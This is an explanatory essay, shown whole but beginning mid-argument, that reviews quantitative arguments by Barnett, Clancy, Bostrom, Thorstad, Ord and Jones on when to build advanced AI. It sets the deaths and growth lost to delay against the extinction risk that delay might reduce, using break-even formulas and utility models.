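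More importantly, AI could save everyone who dies during a pause only if it prevented every death from the day it arrived. New treatments need trials, factories and clinics. A commenter on Barnett's essay argues that more spending on medical research in 1925 would not have made MRI scanners widespread, because they also depended on other industries, such as large-scale helium liquefaction. The commenter predicts that better medical AI alone would not be enough to cure cancer or reverse ageing.

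If the share of deaths AI prevents instead rises steadily from zero to one half over the 20 years after it arrives, a one-year delay lowers the share by 2.5 percentage points in each of those years. That means about 1.6 million additional deaths a year, or 32 million over the 20 years. A slow rollout does not by itself reduce the total. If AI eventually prevented all deaths, a one-year delay would still lead to 63 million additional deaths, spread over the two decades after the pause. The total is smaller if AI never prevents some deaths, if ordinary medicine would have prevented some of the same deaths as AI, or if doctors and builders can use the pause to prepare for what comes after it.

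Barnett would accept a one-year delay if it cut extinction risk by ten percentage points, but he would refuse a ten-year delay that cut it by only one point. Both judgments make sense if one counts only the eight billion people now alive. A ten-point cut saves 800 million lives in expectation, far more than the 63 million people who die in a year. A one-point cut saves 80 million, far fewer than the 630 million who die in ten years, or the roughly 320 million who would die because of a ten-year delay on the slower assumptions. The difficult cases lie between his two examples. If AI would stop all deaths at once, a one-year delay would save as many lives as it lost if it lowered extinction risk by about 0.8 points. On the slower assumptions, the figure is 0.4 points.

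This count treats all deaths alike, although many people who die in an ordinary year are old and extinction would kill everyone, including children. But if AI could stop ageing, an 80-year-old who died just before the cure would lose nearly as much as a child. In 2026, Nick Bostrom modelled when to launch advanced AI, analysing this trade-off for people alive today. Barnett argues separately for leaving later generations out of the count.

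### A year without science

Clancy's report, first published in 2023, estimates both the benefits and the harms of pausing science, as Wiblin wanted done for AI. It considers the danger that biology will advance until small groups, or even individuals, can design viruses deadlier than any in nature. Clancy calls the period after that point the "time of perils" and expects it to begin around 2038. He compares a world in which science continues as usual with one in which it stops for a year.

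A one-year pause in science would reduce later incomes and health. Clancy attributes one percentage point of yearly income growth to technology, and estimates that the pause would cut this to 0.75 points for one year. From then on, everyone would be 0.25 percent poorer than they otherwise would have been, and medical progress would be about seven months behind. These losses would arrive late, because discoveries take about 20 years to become technologies in rich countries and another 54 to reach the average person in the world. In return, the time of perils would begin a year later.

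Clancy explains the balance by imagining a parent who can delay the time of perils by a year. Let d be the extra chance of dying in each year of it, and U the wellbeing of a whole lifetime. An additional year of peril puts the child at risk, and also the grandchild, who will never be born if the child dies. The expected cost is 2dU. The benefits of science come so slowly that only the grandchild receives them. They raise the grandchild's lifetime wellbeing by a fraction x = 0.125 percent through income and y = 0.261 percent through longer life. The parent should let science continue if

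2dU < (x + y)U,

which means that d must be below about 0.19 percent a year.

Clancy estimated the size of the danger using a 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risk with about 170 participants. He used the answers of up to 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, and 14 experts on biological risk. The two groups exchanged arguments for months and still disagreed. Clancy calculates that the superforecasters' answers imply an additional 0.0021 percent chance of death per year, equivalent to one more pandemic as deadly as covid-19 was in 2021 every 48 years. The experts' answers imply an additional 0.0385 percent, equivalent to one such pandemic every two and a half years.

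He expresses the return on science as a multiple of the good done by giving the same money to someone who earns $50,000 a year:

| Assumed danger | Return, simple model | Return, realistic health |
|---|---|---|
| No time of perils | 331 | 69 |
| Superforecasters | 326 | 68 |
| Biological risk experts | 239 | 48 |
| Extra yearly risk at which the return is zero | 0.15 percent | 0.13 percent |

In the simple model, a pause permanently slows population growth, so its effects compound over the centuries. In the realistic version, the number of births stays fixed and medical gains become harder to find. Clancy prefers the realistic version and settles on a return of about 60. In both versions, a pause is worthwhile only if the new biology causes at least as many deaths every year as covid-19 did in 2021, and even the experts expect less than a third of that number.

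The possibility of extinction changes the answer. The superforecasters' answers imply a yearly extinction risk of 0.00016 percent, while the experts' imply 0.023 percent, more than 140 times as high. Whether science is worth such a risk depends on the value of the future that extinction would destroy, which Clancy measures in years of the present world's total wellbeing. With realistic health and the experts' estimate, pausing science is better if the future is worth more than 95 such years. The threshold rises to about 19,000 years with the superforecasters' estimate.

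Clancy applies the test to Tyler Cowen, who expects humanity to last for centuries but not for 50,000 years. If the future held 10,000 years much like the present, Cowen could accept the superforecasters' level of risk but not the experts'. If people in those years were also ten times richer, each year would be worth about 2.2 present years on Clancy's scale, and the whole future would be worth 22,000. Cowen would then have reason to pause science even at the superforecasters' level of risk.

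Clancy thinks there is about a three in four chance that the superforecasters are right. He also thinks that the dangerous discoveries may already have been made, or that faster science may produce defences sooner. Combining these judgments, he finds about a 6 percent chance that faster science is not worth the extinction risk. He acknowledges that the losses in those cases could be large enough to outweigh the gains in the others, but he is reluctant to extrapolate so far beyond historical experience. If the experts have a one in four chance of being right, and one sets aside his other two reasons for optimism, the break-even value of the future in his formula falls from 19,000 years to about 500.

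The returns in the table can't be used as an estimate for AI. Clancy leaves out AI risk because companies, rather than academic scientists, drive progress in AI. He also discounts the future by 2 percent a year for the chance that the world will change too much for past trends to be a guide. Most of that 2 percent is the chance that transformative AI arrives, so the income and health gains he counts are those of a world without transformative AI.

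Even so, AI may resemble the biological case in the timing of its harms and benefits. An engineered virus could spread around the world in weeks, while a new treatment takes decades to reach the average patient. A dangerous AI system might do harm soon after someone built it, while the cures it made possible were still in trials. Many of the people exposed to the risk would then die before the benefits reached them.

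## What delay costs over the very long run

Clancy's verdict on pausing science depended on how much of a future humanity would lose by going extinct. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had tried to measure that future twenty years earlier, and he counted the loss from delay in the same unit, human lives that never happen.

### Potential lives per second

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, starts from the fact that stars are shining on empty space. An advanced civilization could use their energy to support people, so every year that it arrives late costs some people their chance to exist. Bostrom counted them for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies to which ours belongs. It contains about 10¹³ stars. He took from earlier work the estimates that machines built around one star could perform 10⁴² operations per second and that simulating a human mind would need about 10¹⁷. The supercluster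 could therefore run

10¹³ × 10⁴² / 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

minds at once. If each lives for a century, a century of delay costs 10³⁸ lives. Bostrom converts this to about 10²⁹ lives per second. That rounds up a little, because a century has about three billion seconds and the division gives 3 × 10²⁸.

For readers who doubt that a simulation could be a person, he gives a second estimate that assumes ten billion biological humans around each star. The loss is still more than ten trillion lives per second, over a thousand times the number of people now alive.

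On either estimate, bringing space settlement forward by one second would do more good than almost any charity. The argument works for any view that adds up benefits across people and doesn't discount them for coming later, however that view defines a good life. Bostrom points out that one therefore need not be a utilitarian to accept it.

Bostrom nevertheless concludes that utilitarians should put safety ahead of speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays that anyone could cause or prevent last for years or decades, so a delay would lose only a tiny fraction of what extinction would. Bostrom calculates that lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. This is right if the future contains at least a billion good years, since 1 percent of a billion is 10 million. He reduces the utilitarian's task to the maxim "Minimize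 existential risk!" Matthew Barnett replies that machines that replaced humanity might have a valuable future of their own.

The enormous population figures don't affect this result. Whether the supercluster would hold 10³⁸ minds or 10²³ human bodies, the same number multiplies both the years lost to delay and the years lost to extinction, so it cancels out. Only the length of the future matters. Later writers have blurred this point by misapplying Bostrom's title. According to the reference entry *Astronomical waste*, they typically use it to mean the loss from failing to expand into space, whereas Bostrom meant the loss from expanding late.

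On a person-affecting view, Bostrom's conclusion is less clear. He estimates that extinction would cost each of the six billion people alive in 2003 about 40 years of life, a loss in the same broad range as those from world poverty and disease. But he thinks there is at least a 1 percent chance that some people now alive will survive long enough to share in space settlement, perhaps through medicine that reverses ageing. That chance gives a person-affecting utilitarian a strong reason to want speed as well as safety. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, his 2026 model of when to launch advanced AI, examines the trade-off between the two and leaves the impersonal analysis for future work.

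### The break-even reduction in risk

Keep the assumption that every year after the arrival of transformative AI is equally good, and let T be the number of those years and S the probability that humanity survives AI's arrival. Building AI now is worth S × T good years on average. Waiting a year raises the chance of survival by Δp but uses up one of the good years, so it is worth (S + Δp) × (T − 1). Waiting is better if

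Δp > S / (T − 1).

When T is large and survival is likely, the right-hand side, which is the threshold, is about 1/T. The threshold is lower if survival is less likely. At S = 0.8 it is 0.8/T, because there is a 20 percent chance that nobody would have enjoyed the lost year anyway. The formula slightly favours speed because it assigns no value to the year of waiting, although people would live through it much as they live now.

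| Good years ahead | Cut in extinction risk that justifies a one-year delay | Delay that a cut of one percentage point justifies |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 year |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 years |
| 1 million | 1 in a million | 10,000 years |
| 1 billion | 1 in a billion | 10 million years |

Cowen used a horizon of ten thousand years with Wiblin. Ord says that a typical species lasts a million years and that the Earth will stay habitable for about a billion. Descendants who moved to younger or longer-lived stars could last at least a thousand times longer. Ord finds, as in the third row, that over a million-year future, advancing progress by one year is worth about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of survival. He thinks the improvement in survival is much easier to achieve.

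The expansion of the universe carries galaxies permanently out of reach every year. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, considers this as a possible reason for haste and finds that the yearly loss is only about one part in five billion. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) gives the physics behind the figure. A civilization that set out now could reach galaxies about 16.7 billion light years away, and leaving a year later shortens that distance by roughly one light year. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so the loss is about three parts in 16.7 billion, or one in 5.6 billion. If reaching those galaxies is what matters, a year's delay would be justified by an equal reduction in extinction risk.

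All this assumes that a civilization that survives AI will last a very long time. Suppose instead that civilization faces a 1 percent chance of extinction every year, with or without AI. The chance of surviving n years is then 0.99ⁿ, and adding these chances up over all future years gives an expected future of about 100 years. The chance of lasting a thousand years is about 1 in 23,000. Under this assumption, a year's delay loses about 1 percent of the future's expected value, so it has to lower the risk from AI by about a percentage point to be worthwhile. The longtermist case for patience almost disappears, even without discounting future wellbeing.

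### Thorstad's argument from lasting risk

Many longtermists believe that the risk of existential catastrophe is high. Ord puts the probability of one by 2100 at one in six. *High risk, low reward*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, shows that, counterintuitively, a higher risk can make reducing it less valuable.

In Thorstad's simplest model, which he takes from Ord, every century of human life has the same value v, and every century carries the same probability r of extinction. The expected value of the centuries to come is then

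v × (1 − r) / r.

If r is 20 percent, the future is worth only four centuries. If r is 0.1 percent, it is worth nearly a thousand. But if someone removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later risks unchanged, the benefit is f × v, whatever the value of r. Even removing this century's risk completely would gain only one century's worth of value. A higher r means there is more risk to remove, but the people who are saved face the same high risk again in each later century, so their expected future is shorter, and the two effects cancel exactly.

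In a dangerous world, cutting risk by a fixed number of percentage points is worth even less. If the risk per century is r, cutting this century's risk by one point is worth 0.01/r centuries. At r = 20 percent that is five years, compared with Bostrom's answer of more than 10 million. Anyone who accepts Thorstad's simple model and expects risk to stay at 20 percent per century should therefore refuse to delay AI by more than about five years for a one-point gain in safety.

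Later centuries may be much better than this one. Thorstad allows for that by letting the value of a century grow in proportion to the number of centuries elapsed, or to its square. At 20 percent risk per century, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 0.1 centuries like the present one if value stays constant, 0.5 if it grows linearly and 4.5 if it grows with the square. At 0.2 percent risk, it is worth 50 with linear growth and almost 50,000 with quadratic growth. Growth therefore makes survival hugely valuable only if humanity is likely to last long enough to benefit. Even an action that cut the risk by a tenth in every century, from a starting level of 20 percent, would be worth only a little over half a century if value stayed constant.

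Thorstad thinks longtermists can best escape this problem by arguing that the danger is temporary. Thorstad applies the term "time of perils", which Clancy used for an era of engineered viruses, to any period of high existential risk that is followed by safety for those who survive it. If risk stays at 20 percent per century for two centuries and then falls to 0.1 percent, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 16 centuries. That value falls to 2.8 centuries if the dangerous period lasts ten centuries, and to 0.1 if it lasts fifty. Similarly, a person who faces a 20 percent chance of death on each day of one weekend, with a long life to follow, should spend heavily on surviving the weekend. Someone who faces the same odds every day for a year will almost certainly die, and would do better to enjoy the time remaining.

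Thorstad doubts that the danger will end soon enough. Humanity may become wiser and more united, but he thinks risk must fall by far more than this could achieve. Even if a country with a twentieth of the world's people joined a world government, its interest in everyone's survival would become at most twenty times stronger. Settlements on other planets would protect people from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but these make up only a small part of the risk. The settlements would protect much less against an engineered disease or a hostile AI that could travel to the same planets, at least until people had spread across many light years, which would take millennia.

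In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI itself ends the time of perils. For anyone deciding when to build AI, this possibility matters most. The danger from AI might come mainly in one transition, and a well-designed AI might then protect people from pandemics and wars. The time of perils could then be short and the risk after it very low, which is the combination that makes survival now so valuable.

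Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applies the same reasoning to a claim from Bostrom (2013). Bostrom assumed that the Earth could support 10¹⁶ future lives over a billion years, and calculated that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. Thorstad replies that this multiplication works only for the total risk over the billion years, which nobody alive today can control. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the risk in each century could be no more than about two in a million, roughly 100,000 times lower than the 20 percent that some longtermists estimate for this century.

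He also objects to calculations that consider one danger and ignore the others. In 2017 Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the value of spending $250 billion to lower the risk of biological extinction by 1 percent. They assumed that humanity would otherwise last for a million years, and in one of their three models each year of life saved cost between $31 and $1,600. Thorstad added the other existential dangers, for a total risk of 20 percent per century, and assumed the spending would reduce only the present century's risk. The cost per year of life rose to between $60,000 and $3.1 million. With a total risk of 1 percent per century, it was between $3,000 and $150,000. Counting other dangers would also lower the estimated value of a pause that made AI safer, because the people it saved could still die in a nuclear war.

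Thorstad's numbers follow from his assumptions, but they depend on confidence that the risk will stay high. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, allows for uncertainty about this. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that civilization can reach a state of almost no risk, and a 10 percent chance that people saved from one catastrophe would get there before another killed them. Together, these probabilities reduce the value of preventing extinction by a factor of 100, which makes little difference to a number as large as Bostrom's.

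The break-even formula can include the same doubts. If a civilization that survives AI has a 1 percent chance of lasting a billion years and otherwise lasts a century, its expected future is about 10 million years. A one-year delay is then justified if it cuts the risk by one in 10 million. That is a hundred times Bostrom's threshold, but far below the one in 100 that a permanent 1 percent yearly hazard would require. The threshold stays low because the formula averages the possible lengths of the future, and the 1 percent chance of a billion years makes up nearly all of that average.

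One commenter accepts that the reply may succeed but thinks it changes the case for longtermism. The original argument was that dangerous technology could deprive many future people of their lives. The revised argument also assumes a technology powerful enough to remove almost all other risks, and people who doubt that superintelligence is possible have little reason to accept that assumption. Another commenter thinks that settling many star systems would be enough to make complete destruction very unlikely. On either view, the case for patience about AI depends less on the level of risk today than on a serious chance of great safety later.

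### Whether progress brings the end closer

The break-even formula assumes that a late start means one fewer good year for humanity. This is true if civilization will end on a fixed date, but a delay might also postpone the end. Toby Ord examines this difference in an essay for Forethought by considering what would happen if science, the economy, institutions and moral understanding all advanced by one year.

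Ord disputes the usual view that bringing progress forward by a year would benefit everyone from then on. On that view, if life keeps improving, people in 2050 would have the living standards of 2051, people in 2051 those of 2052, and so on. Ord argues that this sequence has to stop somewhere. The problem doesn't show up in models with an infinite future, because there is always another, better year to bring forward. He compares this to a Ponzi scheme in which the debt never falls due.

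An outside event, such as the death of the sun or an asteroid that nobody can deflect, might fix the date when humanity ends. If so, advancing everything else by a year replaces one year at today's quality of life with one year at the quality reached just before the end.

Now suppose instead that civilization ends because of something it does, such as inventing a weapon that inevitably destroys it, exhausting its resources, or decaying under accumulated bureaucracy. If progress comes a year earlier, so does the end. People reach each stage of history sooner, but they lose a year at today's standard and gain no later year to replace it. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving, which gets the listener to the best songs sooner but leaves them with one fewer song.

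Write v₀ for the value of a year now and v₁ for the value of a year at the end. Advancing progress by a year gains v₁ − v₀ if the end date is fixed, and loses v₀ if the end moves forward too. With probability p that the date is fixed, the advance is worthwhile on average if

p × (v₁ − v₀) > (1 − p) × v₀,

which simplifies to p > v₀/v₁. Ord gives the example of final years ten times as good as present ones. The gain is then nine present years in one case and the loss is one in the other, so a chance of just over 10 percent that the end date is fixed is enough to make progress worth advancing. He calls this a promising way to save the case for progress. It does require the last years to be good ones. If civilization spends its final ages dwindling as the stars go out, v₁ could be low even after a magnificent middle period.

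Ord does not estimate p, and he says he is not arguing against progress. He objects that historians and economists defend progress with evidence of how much it has improved people's lives, which cannot show whether progress also shortens humanity's future. Discounting future wellbeing would restore a case for haste, but only by giving less weight to the people living at the end, which he regards as robbing future people to benefit people today.

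Delaying progress has the opposite effects of advancing it. In Ord's example, delaying all progress by a year loses the value of nine years like the present one if humanity's end date is fixed, and gains the value of one if the end moves back as well. If the two cases are equally likely, the average loss is four present years. If the future lasts a million years and its average year is ten times as good as today's, it is worth 10 million present years, and a delay would make up for that loss if it raised the chance of reaching that future by one in 2.5 million.

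In the earlier example of a 1 percent yearly chance of extinction, the danger was present with or without AI, so waiting a year used up one of about 100 expected years. But if the danger begins only when AI arrives, a civilization that waits a year still has its expected century of life with AI, plus the year of waiting.

Delay can also do harm because, as Ord notes, an advance might let humanity skip some of the danger it would otherwise have faced. Bostrom uses the term state risk for the danger a world faces while it lacks the technology to remove some hazard, and each year of delay adds to that risk. The danger of making a new technology is a transition risk, which a delay only postpones unless people use the time to reduce it. If AI would end a state risk of one in a million per year, a one-year delay has to lower the transition risk by at least one in a million to make up for it, a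 thousand times the reduction that Bostrom's billion-year future would require by itself.

Ord doubts that this defence works for progress in general, because nature poses little danger for progress to remove. Humanity has survived for about 2,000 centuries, and the fossil record suggests that the risk of natural extinction is below 1 in 1,000 per century. Progress itself seems to be adding larger dangers. AI could still be an exception if it protected people from dangerous inventions they had already made. Ord suggests advancing some kinds of progress ahead of others.

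### Delaying AI and never building it

Ord's argument compares two futures in which the same progress happens at different times. He says it doesn't settle whether progress is better than stagnation, which for AI is a much larger question than when to build it.

Suppose governments permanently ban advanced AI because they fear extinction, and that without it people can't settle other star systems or protect themselves indefinitely from every natural disaster. People might live on Earth for another 100,000 years, about as well as they do today, until an asteroid or a supervolcano killed them. That is the expected length of the future if natural extinction risk is at the highest level consistent with the fossil record. A billion-year future would be 10,000 times as long, and AI might also have made larger populations and better lives possible.

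A ban of this kind could therefore lose nearly as much as extinction would, and so could itself be an existential catastrophe. On the figures above, never building AI would be better only if AI were more than 99.99 percent likely to cause extinction. A one-year delay would be better if it lowered that probability by one in a billion.

The weak point is the assumption that people could never do these things without AI. Given a hundred thousand years, they might learn to deflect asteroids and travel to other stars by slower methods. The ban would also have to last for thousands of generations, any of which could repeal it. If the ban lapsed after a thousand years, it would have taken up only a millionth of a billion-year future. On this scale, going without AI is disastrous only if something makes it irreversible, such as a world government that nobody can remove or a collapse from which industry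 never recovers.

The possibility still matters for a pause that its supporters intend to be temporary. Let q be the probability that a pause of D years becomes permanent, and h the yearly probability of extinction from other causes that AI would have removed. If a permanent pause would lose almost the whole future, and all these quantities are small, then the pause is worthwhile when

Δp / S > D/T + h × D + q.

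The first term on the right is the value lost to delay, the second is the outside risk during the pause, and the third is the chance that the pause becomes permanent. With a ten-year pause, a future of a billion years, an outside risk of one in 10,000 per year and a 1 percent chance of permanence, the first term is one in 100 million, the second is one in 1,000 and the third is one in 100. If humanity would otherwise have a 90 percent chance of surviving AI, the pause has to lower the risk of extinction by about one percentage point to be worthwhile. Nearly all of that comes from the chance of permanence, so shortening the pause to one year would hardly reduce the requirement unless a shorter pause were also less likely to become permanent.

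## How much extinction risk extra growth could justify

The figure of 99.99 percent for a permanent ban assumes that AI would make civilization last far longer. Economists have studied the narrower question of how much extinction risk people should accept for higher incomes and longer lives. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Charles Jones (2023) gives answers that range from almost no risk to more than 90 percent. Most of that range comes from different assumptions about how much rich people gain from becoming richer and whether AI would also help people live longer.

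### How long to run a dangerous AI

Jones's first model describes a society that can switch on a powerful AI, run it for T years and then switch it off. While the AI runs, consumption per person grows at a yearly rate g, and each year there is a probability δ that the AI kills everyone. Consumption therefore rises from c₀ to c = c₀e^(gT), and humanity survives with probability e^(−δT). For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and danger arrive at once, and that the survivors consume c every year from then on.

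Let u(c) be a person's wellbeing in a year with consumption c, counting death as zero. With N people and a discount rate of ρ, the expected value of running the AI for T years is

e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT)) × N/ρ.

Running it slightly longer has a cost and a benefit. Per year, each person faces an extra probability δ of losing u(c), and the survivors gain g × c in consumption. Each unit of that consumption adds u′(c) to wellbeing, where u′ is the slope of u. The society should keep going while g × c × u′(c) is larger than δ × u(c), and stop when the two are equal. Rearranged, the stopping rule is

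v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c) = g/δ.

The quantity v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. American regulators value a life at around $10 million, so a year of life is worth about $250,000 for a 40-year-old with 40 years left. Jones puts consumption at about $40,000 per person per year, which makes v roughly 6. An AI that raises growth to 10 percent a year is then worth switching on only if the yearly risk of extinction is below a sixth of that growth rate, or about 1.7 percent.

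When to switch it off depends on the curvature of utility, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Jones uses a standard formula:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + ln c when γ = 1.

The constant ū sets how good life is compared with death. When γ is 1, which economists call log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, without limit. When γ is above 1, utility is bounded, meaning wellbeing approaches a ceiling, ū, however rich people become. If today's consumption counts as 1 and γ is 2, matching a v of 6 requires a ū of 7. Wellbeing is then 7 − 1/c, which is 6 today and can never reach 7, so even unlimited wealth would make a year of life only a sixth better than a year of ordinary American life today.

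Suppose the AI brings 10 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction, so that g/δ is 10 and the society should run the AI until v reaches 10. With log utility, v equals 6 + ln c, so consumption has to rise 55-fold. That takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a curvature of 2, v equals 7c − 1, so consumption has to rise by only 57 percent, which takes four and a half years and carries a 4 percent risk. A curvature of 3 roughly halves both the time and the risk. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, g/δ is only 5. Since v starts at 6, the society should never switch the AI on with any of these utility functions.

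Faster growth makes little difference when utility is bounded. At 30 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction, a society whose utility has a curvature of 2, and is therefore bounded, would run the AI for five years and accept a total risk just under 5 percent. With log utility, which is unbounded, it would run the AI for 80 years and accept a 55 percent risk, and consumption would rise more than 20-billion-fold. It is hard to believe that the last few billionfold of that increase would be worth the added risk of extinction.

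The results are also sensitive to the value of a year of life. A later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025), uses $56,000 for American consumption, which lowers v to about 4.5. At a 2 percent yearly risk, the log-utility society that would never have started the AI at the higher v now runs it for five years and accepts a 10 percent chance of extinction. If a year of life is worth only 2 years of income, as on the scale Clancy uses for science policy, the accepted risk rises to 45 percent.

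Poorer people would accept more risk because they have more to gain. With a curvature of 2, someone who consumes half the American average would switch on the 10 percent AI at any yearly risk below 4 percent, while someone who consumes twice the average would do so only below 0.8 percent. People's preferences also differ, and Jones worries about who decides. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), he suggests that the entrepreneurs designing AI may tolerate more risk than the average person.

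Switching off the AI in this model also ends all growth, which overstates the AI's value. Houlden (2024) extends *The AI Dilemma* in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, spreading the extinction risk over time and letting the economy grow at 2 percent a year after the AI is switched off. With nearly logarithmic utility, the best length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15.

### Why the discount rate drops out

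Neither N nor ρ appears in the stopping rule, so a longtermist and an economist who discounts heavily would run the AI for the same time. This surprised Toby Ord, because disagreements about extinction usually turn on the discount rate. Ord, in *Robust Longterm Comparisons*, shows that the result is quite general. Suppose a technology makes every future year k times as good, but humanity survives its arrival only with probability s. The gamble has an expected value of s × k times the value of the future without it, and breaks even when

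s = 1/k.

Discounting shrinks the gain and the loss in the same proportion. The size of the future population and any later extinction risk also affect both in the same proportion, provided that the technology does not change them. A technology that made life ten times better would justify a 90 percent chance of extinction. Ord finds this a little disconcerting, although it follows from what "ten times better" means.

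With a curvature of 2, no amount of wealth could make life ten times better, because the best possible year is worth 7 and today's is worth 6. So k is at most 7/6, and the highest acceptable risk is one in seven, about 14 percent. This limit applies even to an AI that made everyone infinitely rich overnight, in a world where incomes would otherwise never rise again.

### The highest one-time risk worth taking

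In Jones's second model, incomes no longer stand still without AI. Consumption grows by 2 percent a year, and 1 percent of people die each year. Adopting AI carries a one-time, immediate risk of extinction, followed by permanently faster growth if humanity survives. The risk cutoff is the highest probability of extinction at which adopting AI still has a higher expected value than not adopting it.

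With a curvature of 2, the value of the future per person alive today is

7/r − 1/(r + g), where r = ρ − b + m.

Here, b is the birth rate, m is the death rate and r is the effective discount rate, which is lower when the population grows faster. The first term is what the future would be worth if everyone lived at the ceiling from the start. The second is the shortfall while incomes are rising, and faster economic growth shrinks it.

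Jones sets r at 2 percent. Without AI, the future is worth 350 − 25 = 325. With 10 percent growth, it is worth 341.7, so the cutoff is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 percent. If AI brought infinite consumption immediately, the shortfall would vanish and the future would be worth 350. The cutoff would then rise to only 7.1 percent, half the earlier 14 percent, because ordinary growth would eventually provide much of the same benefit.

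The table gives cutoffs for several growth rates. Jones reports the cutoffs for 10 percent growth and for infinite consumption at curvatures of 1.01, 2 and 3, and the rest follow from his formula.

| Curvature | 3 percent growth | 10 percent growth | 30 percent growth | Infinite consumption | 10 percent growth, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log) | 6.5% | 35% | 63% | 93% | 57% |
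| 1.5 | 2.8% | 10% | 14% | 17% | 34% |
| 2 | 1.5% | 4.9% | 6.3% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 1.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% | 27% |

If the curvature of utility is 2 or more, the extinction risk that growth could justify is nearly the same whether AI brings 10 or 30 percent growth. It depends far more on the curvature itself. The blogger harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, puts the measured curvature at around 1.5, which would justify roughly twice as much risk as a curvature of 2.

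The ceiling is also open to challenge. Houlden mentions an argument by the economist Philip Trammell that new products may raise it. An infinitely rich person a thousand years ago could not buy antibiotics, so infinite wealth is probably worth more now than it was then. If AI led to inventions that nobody would otherwise have made, and these doubled the ceiling from 7 to 14, the cutoff for infinite consumption would rise from 7 percent to 54 percent. This is probably the best reply to the bounded-utility argument for caution. But it depends on AI bringing experiences much better than anything money can buy today, and we can't learn whether it would by estimating γ from people's current choices.

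### Longer lives

An AI that could speed up growth fivefold might also cure cancer and heart disease. Jones supposes that it cuts the death rate from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. With a curvature of 2, the cutoff for acceptable extinction risk then rises from 4.9 percent to 29 percent.

Nearly all of this increase comes from longer lives. Halving the death rate lowers r from 2 percent to 1.5 percent, and a steady stream of wellbeing is worth a third more at the lower rate. By Ord's rule, a future that is a third better justifies a 25 percent risk. Even if AI did nothing for growth, the cutoff would be 26 percent. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does, and Jones describes them as "in the same units" as extinction risk. A person who would otherwise die of cancer can rationally accept some chance of dying from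 AI instead.

In the model, the death rate halves on the day AI arrives. If it halved 20 years later, the cutoff would be about 23 percent, and if it halved 50 years later, about 15 percent. A slow rollout of new medicine would therefore weaken the argument but not defeat it.

Jones's 2025 paper cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question's wording. With a curvature of 2, both figures are too high to accept for 10 percent growth alone, but well below the cutoff if AI also doubles lifespans. The economic case for taking such risks therefore depends mostly on AI's medical benefits.

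This also holds if only people alive today count. Since r depends only on the difference between ρ and b, Jones's figures give the same 29 percent cutoff for a planner who takes the person-affecting view, ignoring all future births, and discounts at 1 percent a year.

### What happens when the future counts fully

For a longtermist, the effective discount rate should be close to zero. If AI only raises consumption, the cutoff for acceptable extinction risk also falls toward zero. With a curvature of 2, jumping straight to infinite consumption instead of growing at 2 percent a year is worth about seven extra years at the utility ceiling, however long the future lasts. If civilization would last 10,000 years with a stable population, the cutoff is about 1 in 1,400. If it would last a billion years, the cutoff is about 1 in 140 million.

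These cutoffs are tiny only if growth would continue without AI. If incomes would otherwise stay at today's level forever, AI would improve every future year by up to a sixth, and the 14 percent limit would apply however long civilization lasted. A longtermist who wants to take large risks for the sake of income therefore has to argue that AI would permanently raise the level that civilization eventually reaches.

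Jones finds the opposite when AI also halves the death rate. He lowers ρ − b to −0.45 percent, so r is 0.55 percent without AI and 0.05 percent with it. At a curvature of 2, the future without AI is worth about 1,230 in the same units as before, while the future with AI and infinite consumption is worth 14,000. The cutoff for extinction risk is 91 percent, and it approaches 100 percent as r with AI approaches zero.

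Most of that value belongs to additional people. In the model, every person has the same number of children per year whatever the death rate, so when deaths fall, the population grows faster forever. Half a percentage point of extra annual growth makes the population about 150 times larger after a thousand years than it would otherwise be, and 22,000 times larger after two thousand. The planner accepts a risk of extinction because the population will be so much larger if humanity survives.

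Jones argues that permanently faster population growth isn't essential to the result, and gives a second example. Suppose N people are born each year, each lives for LE years, and nobody discounts the future. Welfare in a typical year is

(1 − δ) × N × LE × u(c).

Doubling life expectancy doubles welfare, which justifies an extinction risk of up to 50 percent. This shows that a large risk can be justified even if the population doesn't grow forever, but the cutoff has fallen from 91 percent, and the number of people alive at any time still doubles. If the Earth could support only a fixed number of people, longer lives would mean fewer births, and the total years of life would stay the same. Longer lives would then add no welfare in the model, and the cutoff would return to almost zero. A longtermist might still prefer long lives for other reasons, such as the grief that deaths cause, but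 Jones's formula doesn't include them.

Jones revised the paper before *American Economic Review: Insights* published it in 2024, and the longtermist cutoff is now much lower than the 90 percent in the 2023 version. His October 2025 slides, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, give the cutoff for halved mortality as 25 percent, even if the social discount rate falls to zero. Houlden explains that the cutoff fell because the revised model uses one discount rate for comparing generations and another for each person's own later years. Longtermists can set the first to zero while individuals still discount their own futures at 1 percent. Doubling a lifespan from 100 years to 200 then makes a life worth a third more to the person living it, which again gives 25 percent.

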